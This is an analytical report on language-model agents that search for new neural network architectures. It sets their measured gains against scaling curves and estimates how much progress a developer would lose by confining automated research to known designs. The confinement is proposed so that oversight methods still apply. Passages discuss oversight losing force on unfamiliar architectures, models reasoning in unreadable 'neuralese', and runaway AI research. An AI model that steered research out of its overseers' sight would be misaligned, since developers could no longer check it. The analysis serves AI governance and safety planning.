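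Primer (2021) came from a search over programs built from basic mathematical operations. Most of its benefit came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the activation function, and mixing each query, key and value with those of the two tokens before it. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute to match an older transformer. Developers didn't adopt the whole design, but Nvidia has used the squared activation in its Nemotron models, and Canon layers use a similar kind of short-range mixing. Canon layers give a gain of about 1.4 times over a modern transformer, so Primer's fourfold gain probably came partly from its weaker baseline.

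### ASI-Arch

With language models, a search no longer needs a fixed list of parts, because the models can write code for any design they can describe. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASI-Arch, a system that searches this way. One agent proposed a design and wrote the code, a second trained the model and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results for the next round. The agents could also consult notes on about 100 research papers. They were asked to improve DeltaNet, the recurrent design from which Gated DeltaNet developed.

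The search trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens each. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than existing designs of this kind. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best averaged 52.01 across 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba-2.

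The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. A commentary called *ASI-ARCH* calls the tone "pure hype" but describes the system as a powerful tool for small research teams. The results support this more modest view.

The 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet is weak evidence, because it belongs to the best of five finalists and a single test can move the average by almost half a point. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below the older DeltaNet, mostly because of one set of yes-or-no questions. The other four finalists led DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.75 points. Averaged over all five, the improvement was 0.77 points on tests that had guided the search but only 0.29 on new ones.

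During training, the new designs also processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, but DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text in the time the new designs took. The main comparison also doesn't include a transformer.

Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and they take this as a sign that discoveries grow steadily with compute. But the count includes every design that meets a fixed threshold, so it could keep growing at the same rate even if the best design never improved. They also report that average loss and test scores among the leading candidates kept improving late in the search, which is better evidence.

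Few of the ideas were new. A language model classified the source of each component in the 105 successful designs and traced 48.6% to the research papers, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original ideas. The best designs mostly combined learned gates with short convolutions, which human researchers already used. When the team turned what it had learned into rules and applied them to other recurrent designs, gated linear attention gained 2.05 points, but Mamba-2 gained only 0.35 and a third design gained 0.14. The team thinks this is partly because the last two were already heavily optimized.

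### What agents found in 2026

Many recent systems build on "autoresearch", a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes it, a language-model agent edits a training script, trains a model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the loss improves or restores the old script if it doesn't. Karpathy's own search produced mostly routine tuning, along with two architectural changes.

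*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a wider range of goals. Each search started from a 50-million-parameter language model and pursued one of nine targets, such as using the fewest parameters or the least training time, while keeping the loss below a limit. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra had up to 100 experiments per target, each with ten minutes of training. The best results with Opus 5 cut parameters from 50 million to 13 million, training time from 600 seconds to 210, and peak training memory from 44 gigabytes to 0.4. Some of these savings may come from the loss limit, which allowed slightly worse predictions than the starting model's.

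Chen and colleagues list 32 findings across all targets, 20 of which the agents had accepted as improvements during the search. Many were architectural, including a looped transformer and layers that share keys and values. The agents found the looped design while trying to reduce the number of parameters. It replaced eight different layers with one layer applied eight times, so it did not lengthen the chain of hidden steps. Other findings reduced the optimizer's memory use or sped up text generation. Most of these ideas closely resemble published work, though the details often differ.

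*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for architectural changes only. A team of 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer version of the recurrent layer in several hybrids. Each agent had a different scientific background, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. Over 80 rounds, the agents trained 63 designs, each with about 150 million parameters. The winning design adds a second memory that contributes the same information for every query. When a prediction is wrong, the network corrects this memory first, then uses the original memory matrix to fit the remaining error.

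The winner stayed ahead at 1.3 billion parameters with the same training compute, but by a smaller margin. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3.1% lower than Gated DeltaNet-2's at the small size and 1.9% lower at the large one. On a set of retrieval tasks, its lead fell from 4 points to 0.4. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that the gain grows with scale.

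In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (2026), Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta had 11 agents arrange known building blocks into new transformers and transformer–Mamba hybrids. They report that their best billion-parameter designs improved accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8% over Meta's Llama 3.2 design. Another 20 agents wrote new forms of attention and improved training scripts. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that works on training data and training algorithms as well as architecture.

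| System | Types of improvement |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Mostly training recipe, with two architectural changes |
| Chen and colleagues | Architecture, training recipe and hardware efficiency |
| Liu and colleagues | Architecture |
| Pepe and colleagues | Architecture and training recipe |
| *ASI-Evolve* | Architecture, data and training recipe |

Most of the improvements on this list are architectural, mainly because that is what the teams asked for. Liu and colleagues kept everything outside the recurrent layer the same, and Chen and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed pool of text, so neither search could have shown whether better data helps more. The results show that agents can find architectural improvements, but they provide little evidence about where agents would find most of their gains if they could change anything.

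Chen and colleagues made one relevant comparison, with a conventional tuning program that could only adjust a predefined list of settings. The program cut training time to 510 seconds, while the agents using Opus 5 cut it to between 210 and 270. But the program was not a language model, so the gap could reflect the agents' greater freedom, their better search ability, or both. A cleaner test would compare the same agent with and without that freedom. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) does this by forbidding architectural changes in some of its runs. Repeating that test with large language models, and letting the agents change the data too, would answer the question much more directly.

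### Designs that lose when small and win when large

The biggest obstacle for all these systems is that a design's advantage may appear only with a large compute budget. Suppose the current design follows the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093), and a hypothetical new design follows L = 1.9 + 150·C^(−0.105). The new design has a higher loss at small compute budgets because its coefficient is larger, but its loss falls faster as compute grows.

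| Training compute | Loss, current design | Loss, rival | Rival's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.73 | 3.83 | 0.5 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.68 | 2.63 | 1.8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.23 | 2.18 | 5.9 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the rival looks like a clear failure, because the current design matches it with about half the compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the current design would need almost six times the compute to match the rival. A search that tests a thousand designs at 10^18 FLOP each uses 10^21 FLOP in total and rejects the rival. Testing the same designs at 10^22 FLOP each would reveal its advantage, but would take 10^25 FLOP, about three times the compute that Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

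The agents' tests have been smaller still. The first stage of ASI-Arch used roughly 10^17 FLOP per design, as did the ten-minute runs in *Auto-Research Arena*, and Liu and colleagues' small models used about 10^19. Tests of this size would probably still have been enough to notice the transformer, which was already at least 14 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^17 FLOP on Gundlach and colleagues' curves. Small tests miss designs that overtake the current one only at much larger amounts of compute.

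Small tests also produce the opposite error of overrating some innovations. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they retrained six of their winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. Some kept their lead for 40 to 50 minutes, but all six were behind the original program by the end. This was mainly because the agents had tuned the learning rate to fall almost to zero in a short run, so the models learned very slowly for the rest of a long one.

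Chen and colleagues fixed that problem by giving an agent the collected ideas and starting a new search with an hour of training per run. The resulting model's training loss was 2.8% lower than the original program's for the same compute. For the same amount of text, it was 4.9% lower, but that figure overstates the improvement because the new design used more compute per token.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, found similar trouble in image recognition. Over about ten weeks, a single agent ran roughly 100 experiments on an unusual vision transformer, using 2,400 GPU-hours. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on small photographs, and the agent later struggled when it applied choices from small problems to larger ones. The agent kept a change only if the score improved immediately, and Safdar and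 Saadeldin blame this rule for most of its preference for small, safe steps. An agent following the same rule would discard the rival in the table after one test.

### How much compute past innovations took

Past human research gives some idea of how much compute it takes to find a good design. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the training compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

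| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

The transformer, the most important design in the table, also took the least compute to demonstrate. Its developers trained every model on one machine with eight chips, while latent attention took about 3,900 times as much compute. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight modern chips, could still have developed about half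 of the 36 innovations.

Some of this growth may reflect larger budgets. Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. But a later improvement also has to beat a stronger baseline, usually by a smaller margin, and confirming that takes larger tests or more of them.

The compute totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that an innovation built on, and most of the later work to check that it holds up in large models. They therefore measure the compute needed to demonstrate a successful design, which can be far less than the compute needed to find it. In an automated search, the unsuccessful designs use most of the compute. ASI-Arch's first stage alone used roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about five times the transformer's total, to find designs that were perhaps one point better.

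Barnett's list also gives a rough baseline for human researchers. Of its 36 innovations, only 8 are architectural, while 16 make better use of hardware or spread training across many chips. These counts don't measure the size of each gain, and the transformer is one of the eight. But they suggest that even if agents made many more discoveries, most could easily be outside architecture.

### Can agents find these designs more cheaply?

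Agents could test each design at several small sizes and extrapolate its loss curve, a method called a scaling ladder. In the invented example, the rival's loss is 0.20 higher than the current design's at 10^17 FLOP, 0.11 higher at 10^18 and 0.04 higher at 10^19. From this trend, an agent could predict that the curves would soon cross. Together, the three runs would take about a thousandth of the compute of one run at 10^22 FLOP.

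Real ladders are harder to read. Merrill and colleagues' ladder, for example, left it uncertain whether their hybrid would have any advantage at 10^22 FLOP. An agent that compares hundreds of designs this way will find some curves that look steeper by chance. It would need larger runs to tell which curves are actually steeper, but far fewer than if it tested every design at full size.

Some evidence suggests that designs that do best in small models can keep their advantage at much larger sizes. In *Composer*, Acun et al. (2026) used small models to search for hybrid designs, then enlarged the best ones. These had lower loss than Llama 3.2's design at every size from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. Pepe and colleagues started with models of a few million parameters, and their best designs still beat Llama 3.2's at a billion.

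Pepe and colleagues also report that one of their transformers "scales 54%" faster than Llama 3.2. If that means a 54% larger exponent, the improvement would be extraordinary, exceeding the 39% difference between the LSTM and the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A curve fitted over a narrow range of sizes can easily exaggerate such a difference. Training the design with 10^23 FLOP or more would test the claim.

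However, both searches enlarged only the designs that did best when small. Their results show that a good small design can remain good when enlarged, but not that a ladder can identify a design that does worse than others when small and better when large. None of the agent systems described here has reported finding such a design.

Better experiments may help more than better extrapolation. Because noise can hide differences between architectures in small-scale comparisons, Allen-Zhu trained models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as reasoning through several steps. Those tests led to Canon layers, which also helped in his larger runs. A human researcher designed the tasks, but agents could use the same method.

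Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that agents can learn more from the same number of experiments. They scored each design by its average improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modelling, common sense and retrieval, scaled so that the three counted about equally. The full team's best design scored 1.04, compared with 0.54 for the best design found without the scientific backgrounds and 0.56 for the best found without the agents' private notes. Each figure comes from a single search, so some of the difference could be luck. The choice of score mattered too. When the agents tried to improve only language modelling, they found a design that was much better at predicting the last word of a passage but worse at common sense and retrieval.

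Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may reveal useful designs that nobody could have recognized before. On this view, agents with a fixed compute budget would eventually run out of useful designs to find, however many ideas they had.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks large gains at a fixed amount of training compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. He doesn't rule out that far more capable AI researchers could succeed. His guess is reasonable, but human researchers' failure to find such gains is weaker evidence about agents that can run thousands of well-chosen experiments and write fast code for each unfamiliar design.

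Current agents are already good at much of this work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score. These skills should make it easier to implement a new design and tune it properly, which would remove one of the established transformer's advantages. But an optimization task comes with a score to improve, and a small model's score can be misleading when the goal is a better large model. METR's results don't show whether agents can tell which designs are worth testing at large scale despite disappointing results in small models.

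## What confining automated research to known designs would cost

Developers worked out their oversight methods on known designs, and most of their evidence about models' values comes from those designs too. If automated researchers switched to an unfamiliar architecture, that evidence might no longer apply, while people would be checking less of the research themselves. Confining automated researchers to known designs avoids this risk, but developers would lose any performance gains from other designs.

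### From a lost gain to a delay

Suppose the rule makes a developer forgo a compute-equivalent gain of M. The developer's effective compute still grows by a factor of G each year, from more chips, better data and permitted kinds of software progress. Once it has grown by a further factor of M, the developer is where it would have been with the forbidden design. This takes:

delay in years = ln M / ln G

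If G is 10, forgoing a 7.2-fold gain causes a delay of ln 7.2 / ln 10 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. The table gives the delay for four sizes of gain and four growth rates.

| Forgone gain (M) | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 16 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 0.9 months | 0.7 months |
| 7.2 | 1.8 years | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 77 | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
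| 352 | 5.3 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

The smallest gain is from one year of better model recipes, at the rate Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025. The other three are estimates for the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.2, and the latest estimates from Gundlach and colleagues are 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets.

A G of 10 is only an illustration. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year and that algorithms were improving 4.5-fold, which together give a G of about 16. Fivefold growth in compute and the tenfold software progress that Ho guessed for Epoch AI give 50, or 10 if software progress is only twofold, the low end of Ho's interval. A G of 3 might describe a developer who can no longer get many more chips.

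These estimates of G are slightly too high for a developer confined to known designs, because they include gains from new architectures. Removing a 1.24-fold architectural gain from Redwood Research's estimate of 16 leaves about 13, which lengthens each delay by less than 10%.

Each entry also assumes that the developer misses only one gain. If permitted progress continues at tenfold a year and the rule makes the developer miss another 1.24-fold gain every year, it falls about a month further behind each year and would be 11 months behind after a decade.

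Automation could change M and G together. If agents did ten years' worth of research on model recipes in one year, recipes would improve by 1.24^10, or 8.6-fold. If agents sped up all other software research by as much, the confined developer would also make ten years' worth of permitted gains that year. On Redwood Research's growth figures, it would then need less than two extra months to make up the 8.6-fold loss. If agents sped up only the search for better model recipes, it would need about ten months. The delay therefore depends partly on whether agents are unusually good at designing architectures, and their results so far don't show that.

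### Gains that grow with compute

Forbidding a design that gives the same gain at every scale causes a fixed delay as long as G stays the same. If the gain grows with compute, the delay lengthens every year.

The scaling exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, show how quickly this could happen. To match the improvement a transformer developer gets from a tenfold increase in compute, an LSTM developer has to increase compute by 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24-fold. If both can manage only tenfold a year, the LSTM developer takes 1.39 years to match each year of the transformer developer's progress.

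Suppose a new design starts out 7.2 times as efficient as the permitted ones, and its curve is steeper by the same proportion as the transformer's was.

| Years of tenfold growth | Gain if constant | Delay | Gain if growing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 0.9 years | 7.2 | 0.9 years |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.9 years | 18 | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 7.2 | 0.9 years | 105 | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.9 years | 630 | 2.8 years |

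The example treats all growth in effective compute as extra training compute. If the gain grew only with training compute, and training compute rose fivefold a year, the delay would lengthen by about three months a year instead of nearly five.

No known rival has shown a curve like this. But a developer that discovered such a design after confining its automated research to known ones for several years would already be far behind, and the gap would still be growing.

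### How the permitted list changes the cost

A list that allowed only dense transformers with full attention would set developers back immediately. They would lose mixture of experts, which cuts the compute needed about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP on the best-supported estimate, and hybrid layers, which cut it about 1.5-fold. If those gains multiply, M is about 10, and the delay is about a year when G is 10. With the lower, 2-fold estimate for mixture of experts, the delay would be about six months.

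The loss from giving up mixture of experts would also grow with compute. For a very sparse design, Tian and colleagues' formula puts the loss at about 18-fold at 10^26 FLOP. This is only a rough indication, because they tested the formula at far smaller budgets. Such a list would also exclude Kimi K3 and many other current models, so developers would have to abandon systems that people already use.

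If the list of permitted designs included mixture of experts and the current hybrids, the rule would take nothing away at first. It would slow progress only by excluding designs that nobody has invented yet. If those arrive at the recent pace of improvement in model recipes, the rule would delay progress by about a month each year.

Restricting training methods as well would cause a much longer delay. Missing another improvement as large as reasoning training, which gave about a tenfold gain on suitable benchmarks, would set the developer back a year at a G of 10. A broad restriction would also lower G, because it would block much of the progress that could make up for the missing gains.

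Redwood Research's figures show how large this second effect could be. If a rule froze all algorithms and left compute to grow 3.5-fold a year, the developer would forgo a 4.5-fold gain every year, and each year under the rule would add 1.2 years of delay. If the rule covered only architecture, and architecture supplied 20% of software progress on a log scale, the developer would forgo 4.5^0.2, or 1.35-fold, a year, and each year would add about six weeks of delay. Even a complete freeze on algorithms might allow progress through data that companies pay people to produce, which Redwood Research's article counts separately.

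Limiting hidden reasoning would probably slow AI progress less than restricting research to a list of named designs, because it could permit many new forms of attention. But it would exclude heavily looped transformers. OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth in Astra suggests that these have some value, but doesn't show how much.

### Rare jumps

The average share of past progress that came from architecture is a poor guide to the risk of missing another advance like the transformer. Suppose the chance of discovering a new design with a 77-fold gain is 10% each year. At a G of 10, one year of confinement would then cause an expected delay of a little over two months. In most years, confinement would cause no delay. Over five years, however, there would be a 41% chance of at least one such discovery, and missing it would put the confined developer almost two years behind.

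The 10% is a guess based on one event in about a decade, the transformer, which isn't enough to establish a rate. Redwood Research's article warns that algorithmic progress has been uneven and that larger shifts than the recent ones are possible. A developer deciding whether to accept confinement should therefore plan for an unlikely large loss as well as the average one.

### Cheaper answers and longer texts

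M counts only training compute, so it can miss changes that matter a lot to customers. Redwood Research's article lists longer context and better code for running models among improvements that can raise useful performance without lowering loss.

For hybrids, for example, the training gain of about 1.5-fold that Merrill and colleagues found corresponds to a delay of only two months. But hybrids also need less memory than models with full attention in every layer, so a server could handle nearly four times as many 32,000-token texts at once. A company that couldn't use hybrids might have to charge more for long documents or coding sessions, or accept lower profits, even if its model was just as capable.

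The cost of running models also limits how much research a developer can automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In its model, this requires progress in both capability (AI can do more kinds of research task) and efficiency (each unit of compute produces more research on the tasks AI already does). The paper expresses each as a return on research effort, and both returns must exceed 1 for research to accelerate. Its central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

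The efficiency return is proportional to the pace of efficiency progress. If confinement removed a tenth of that progress, the central estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.96, just below the threshold. The interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the real value could be on either side of the threshold. Still, a small slowdown in efficiency progress could matter a lot to a developer counting on self-accelerating research, while anyone who considers that acceleration dangerous would see the slowdown as a benefit.

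### Two proposals to restrict research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter regime than confinement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some models released in 2025 were already over the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

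The agreement also restricts research, for three reasons. First, steady progress would allow ever more capable models under a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues use Ho's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers. Second, progress could jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer's 7.2-fold gain and point out that a similar discovery could come with little warning. Third, an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute.

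Part of the agreement closely resembles a permitted list. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, possibly from a whitelist. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think countries could also use interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

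*Article VIII*, from a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how broad such restrictions could be. It covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient, and any research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. An international body would classify each restricted activity as banned or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled ones. Better optimizers and data methods could fall under these terms as easily as new architectures. If governments enforced a complete research ban along with a fixed compute limit, G would be 1 and the delay would never end. Scher and colleagues want such a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely.

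AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends slowing algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and many companies advance together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

Under the restriction described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium of countries decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then only about 1.3- to 2-fold a year. If training budgets follow the same path and software doesn't improve, forgoing a 7.2-fold gain causes a delay of 1.2 years when compute grows fivefold a year, and more than four years when it grows 1.6-fold.

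Confinement fits this plan well. AI developers could use the extra compute to run large models that reason in readable text. Without that compute, they might use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought agrees that growth through compute is probably safer for this reason.

But it also argues that the plan would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden gains at once, on far more chips than were available when the pause began. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast, so the 100-fold growth expected by 2033 would make it about 25 times as fast.

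The same problem arises on a smaller scale if a single developer confines its automated research to known designs. A developer that buys 7.2 times as many chips to make up for a lost 7.2-fold gain will still have them if it later abandons the rule. By AI Futures Project's estimate, runaway progress would then be about four times as fast.

Forethought tentatively favours starting with the opposite approach, halting compute growth and letting software improve slowly. One advantage is that governments could later switch to growth through compute, whereas destroying existing data centres would be much harder. The disadvantage is that developers would probably have to move to neuralese sooner, which confinement is meant to prevent.

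### Do scale-dependent gains favour compute caps?

Forethought draws two policy conclusions from the evidence that algorithmic gains grow with compute. First, a limit on training compute would work better than earlier estimates implied, because it would also stop much of the measured software progress. This would reduce the need to restrict research. Second, restricting research while compute grows would work worse, because good new designs would become more valuable and harder to overlook.

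Forethought's figures show how much the first conclusion could matter. They imply that software efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A run at that limit would match the models those runs produce in about five years if efficiency doubled every 7 months, and in almost ten if it doubled every 13.

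That is a substantial improvement, but it addresses only the first of Scher and colleagues' three reasons for restricting research. Almost all of the slower progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the move to the transformer, so the main threat to a compute limit would be another such jump. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is high enough for a new design to show an advantage, as the transformer did with far less compute. A cap would stop that advantage from growing further, but developers would keep whatever advantage the design had at the cap.

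The evidence is also mostly about pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that the gains from reasoning training grow with compute too, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI's Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, a cap would leave an important source of progress in place.

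Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, raises another problem with how companies measure progress. When a method's gain grows with scale, measuring it across many years of scaling can greatly inflate an estimate of software progress, but most companies probably compare this year's methods with last year's. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. Last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To find the gain at constant compute, the company would train a model with the new methods and the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If last year's methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

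The LSTM and transformer curves support Davidson's point, since even with such different slopes, tripling compute enlarges the measured gain only about 1.5-fold. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that companies calculate them this way. If the rumours are right, progress at constant compute could still be about 6.5-fold a year, and a run at the 10^24 limit would match the largest current runs in little more than three years. It would probably take longer, because a cap would also slow progress by preventing large experiments. Davidson asks companies to publish both measurements, which would settle much of the question.

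The evidence supports only part of Forethought's first conclusion. A compute cap would remain effective for longer if most gains depend on scale, but that could mean anywhere from about three years to ten, and a single discovery could shorten the period. The case for also restricting research is weaker as a result, but it remains.

The second conclusion matters more for a developer that accepts confinement without any limit on compute. Forethought describes *AI 2040* as raising training runs from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Suppose a forbidden design is as good as the permitted ones at 10^26 FLOP, but its curve is steeper by the same proportion as the transformer's was. By 10^32, it would be about 50 or 200 times as efficient as the permitted designs, depending on which design's budget is held fixed. Companies would then have a strong reason to break the rule. If the best remaining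 designs instead resemble hybrids, with a fixed 1.5- to 2-fold gain in efficiency, that reason would hardly get stronger as training runs grew.

Scale-dependence also makes enforcement easier in one respect. A design that helps only in enormous training runs is useless to a small secret project, and governments can monitor a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. Forethought recommends favouring algorithms of this kind for a similar reason, since projects with little compute would gain nothing by stealing them. Growing compute would make a forbidden design easier to discover, but governments might still be able to prevent its use.

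### When confinement is cheap and when it is costly

Confining automated research to known designs seems to sacrifice little if the list of permitted designs includes everything developers use now. They would keep mixture of experts, hybrids and all the small components, along with every future improvement in data and training methods. Better model recipes have recently added about a month of progress a year, and that figure includes gains from optimizers, which the rule would permit. The last very large improvement, reasoning training, needed no new architecture. The rule also binds only automated researchers, so people could keep looking for new designs at the usual pace, and the loss would be whatever agents would have found beyond that.

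A developer could also make up for the loss with more chips instead of more time. Replacing a 1.24-fold gain takes 24% more training compute, which is expensive but possible for a company whose budget already grows several-fold a year.

The first argument against confinement is that a developer confined alone could lose its lead to a rival's single discovery, and the least cautious company might then set the direction of the field. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At a G of 10, a rival that found a forbidden design with a gain of 3.2 would make up six months at once. A gain the size of a hybrid's would be too small, but even the lowest estimate of the transformer's gain would be more than enough.

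The rule could also delay progress more just when automation makes it most relevant. If chip supplies stop keeping pace and developers use up the easy improvements in data, G will fall and every missed gain will take longer to make up. New architectures might then be one of the few large sources of progress left. At a G of 3, missing a design as good as the transformer would delay progress by between 1.8 and 5.3 years.

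The record since 2018 fits better with the view that confining automated research to known designs would slow progress only a little, and none of the known alternatives to current designs would change that. The restriction would slow progress much more if it blocked a major new architecture. Such a discovery may never come, but the loss would be too large to ignore. Allowing new designs onto the list of permitted designs after a review would reduce that risk considerably. If reviewers needed six months to check that oversight still worked on a new architecture, the rule would delay its use by about six months, whether the gain was 7-fold or 352-fold. This would work only if someone was still looking for new designs and testing the promising ones at a large enough scale to recognize their value.
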